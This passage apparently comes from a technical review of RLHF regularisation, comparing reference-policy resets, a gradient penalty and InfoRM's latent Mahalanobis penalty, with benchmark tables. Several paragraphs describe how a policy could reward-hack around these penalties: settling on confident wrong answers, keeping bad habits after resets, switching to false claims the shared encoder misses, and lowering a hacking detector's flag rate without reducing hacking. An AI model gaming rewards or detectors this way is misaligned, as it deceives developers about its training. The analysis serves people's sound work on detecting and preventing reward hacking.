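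Resetting the reference policy has a similar effect. The code periodically replaces π_ref with the current policy and continues training. If each phase between resets reached its exact optimum, i phases would give the same policy as one phase with coefficient β/i. In practice, no fixed β matched the resets. After each reset, the gradient grew, then shrank once the reward levelled off. The reward model's error on the policy's own responses fell as the gradient shrank.

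On Reddit summaries, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, measured with a stronger reward model. Three of the four models improved, while Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed almost level (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them).

Ackermann and colleagues then compared both methods with a KL penalty on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results against reference responses.

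| Qwen2.5 size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | KL with resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

In the GSM8K experiments with a judge, the gradient penalty raised accuracy to 41.0% for the smaller model and 67.8% for the larger one, well above the accuracy with the KL penalty. It also gave the best results with the rule-based reward. All these models are small, and we don't yet know whether the advantage holds at larger scales.

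A policy could exploit gradient regularisation by becoming certain of a bad answer. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and one logit controls the probability p of the first, the gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. The penalty therefore makes it harder for the rewarded response to become common, but once p passes one half, it pushes p towards 1, whether or not the reward is correct. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method may favour flat but wrong optima, and that the gradient's size would then be a misleading warning sign, though they did not observe this in their experiments.

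Resetting the reference model to the current policy removes the penalty for everything the policy has already learned. If a policy moves 10 nats from the reference by learning a bad habit, it can keep that habit after the reset without further penalty and move another 10 nats by learning something else. Developers who use resets should keep measuring KL divergence from the original model, because KL from the latest reference doesn't show the total drift.

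### Penalties inside the reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures drift in the reward model's internal representation. Its reward model, InfoRM, encodes each response as a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and computes the reward from that vector. Training limits how much information the vector can carry, so that it keeps only what predicts human preferences.

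The penalty compares each new response with responses from the fine-tuned model before RL. With s as the new response's latent vector, and m and Σ as the mean and covariance of the earlier vectors, it uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D(s) = √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m))

This distance accounts for how much the earlier responses vary in each direction. A shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but as 5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. The RL objective subtracts a multiple of D from the reward.

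Miao and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and asked GPT-4 to compare their responses. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses for the latent penalty, and the rest are ties. Every run used InfoRM as its reward model.

| Model | Helpfulness, against KL | Helpfulness, against no penalty | Harmlessness, against KL | Harmlessness, against no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
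| Llama2-7B | 57.0 / 13.0 | 28.2 / 24.2 | 30.0 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7 / 15.9 | 31.5 / 19.4 | 33.3 / 27.2 | 42.0 / 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.5 / 28.1 | 31.6 / 27.5 | 34.8 / 19.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4 / 16.8 | 25.8 / 20.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 | 43.6 / 17.9 |

On helpfulness, the latent penalty was much better than the KL penalty but only somewhat better than no penalty, so much of its advantage over the KL penalty probably came from avoiding that penalty's restrictions. On harmlessness, where Miao and colleagues found more reward hacking, the latent penalty was clearly better than no penalty but only slightly better than the KL penalty.

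The reward and the penalty depend on the same encoder, so they can fail together. If the encoder discards the difference between a true claim and a false one, a policy can switch to false claims without changing its reward or its penalty. A KL penalty on tokens would at least reflect the change in wording. Developers also can't simply add the latent penalty to an ordinary reward model, because when Miao and colleagues examined one, the outliers in its latent space were scattered and didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses.

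The formula also rewards a loss of variety. If the latent vectors have 100 dimensions and are roughly normally distributed, a typical response from the original model lies about 10 units from the mean. A policy that always writes responses close to the mean therefore gets a lower penalty than the original model. An exact KL penalty is never lower for another policy than for the original model.

Miao and colleagues also use the distance to detect reward hacking. They flag a response if fewer than 1% of the original model's responses would have a larger distance. In their runs with an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged responses rose sharply as hacking began. This share is less informative for a policy trained to keep the distance small, because the penalty may have lowered the share without reducing hacking. In a separate check, GPT-4 also labelled fewer responses as hacked with the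 latent penalty, which is better evidence because the policy wasn't trained on those labels.
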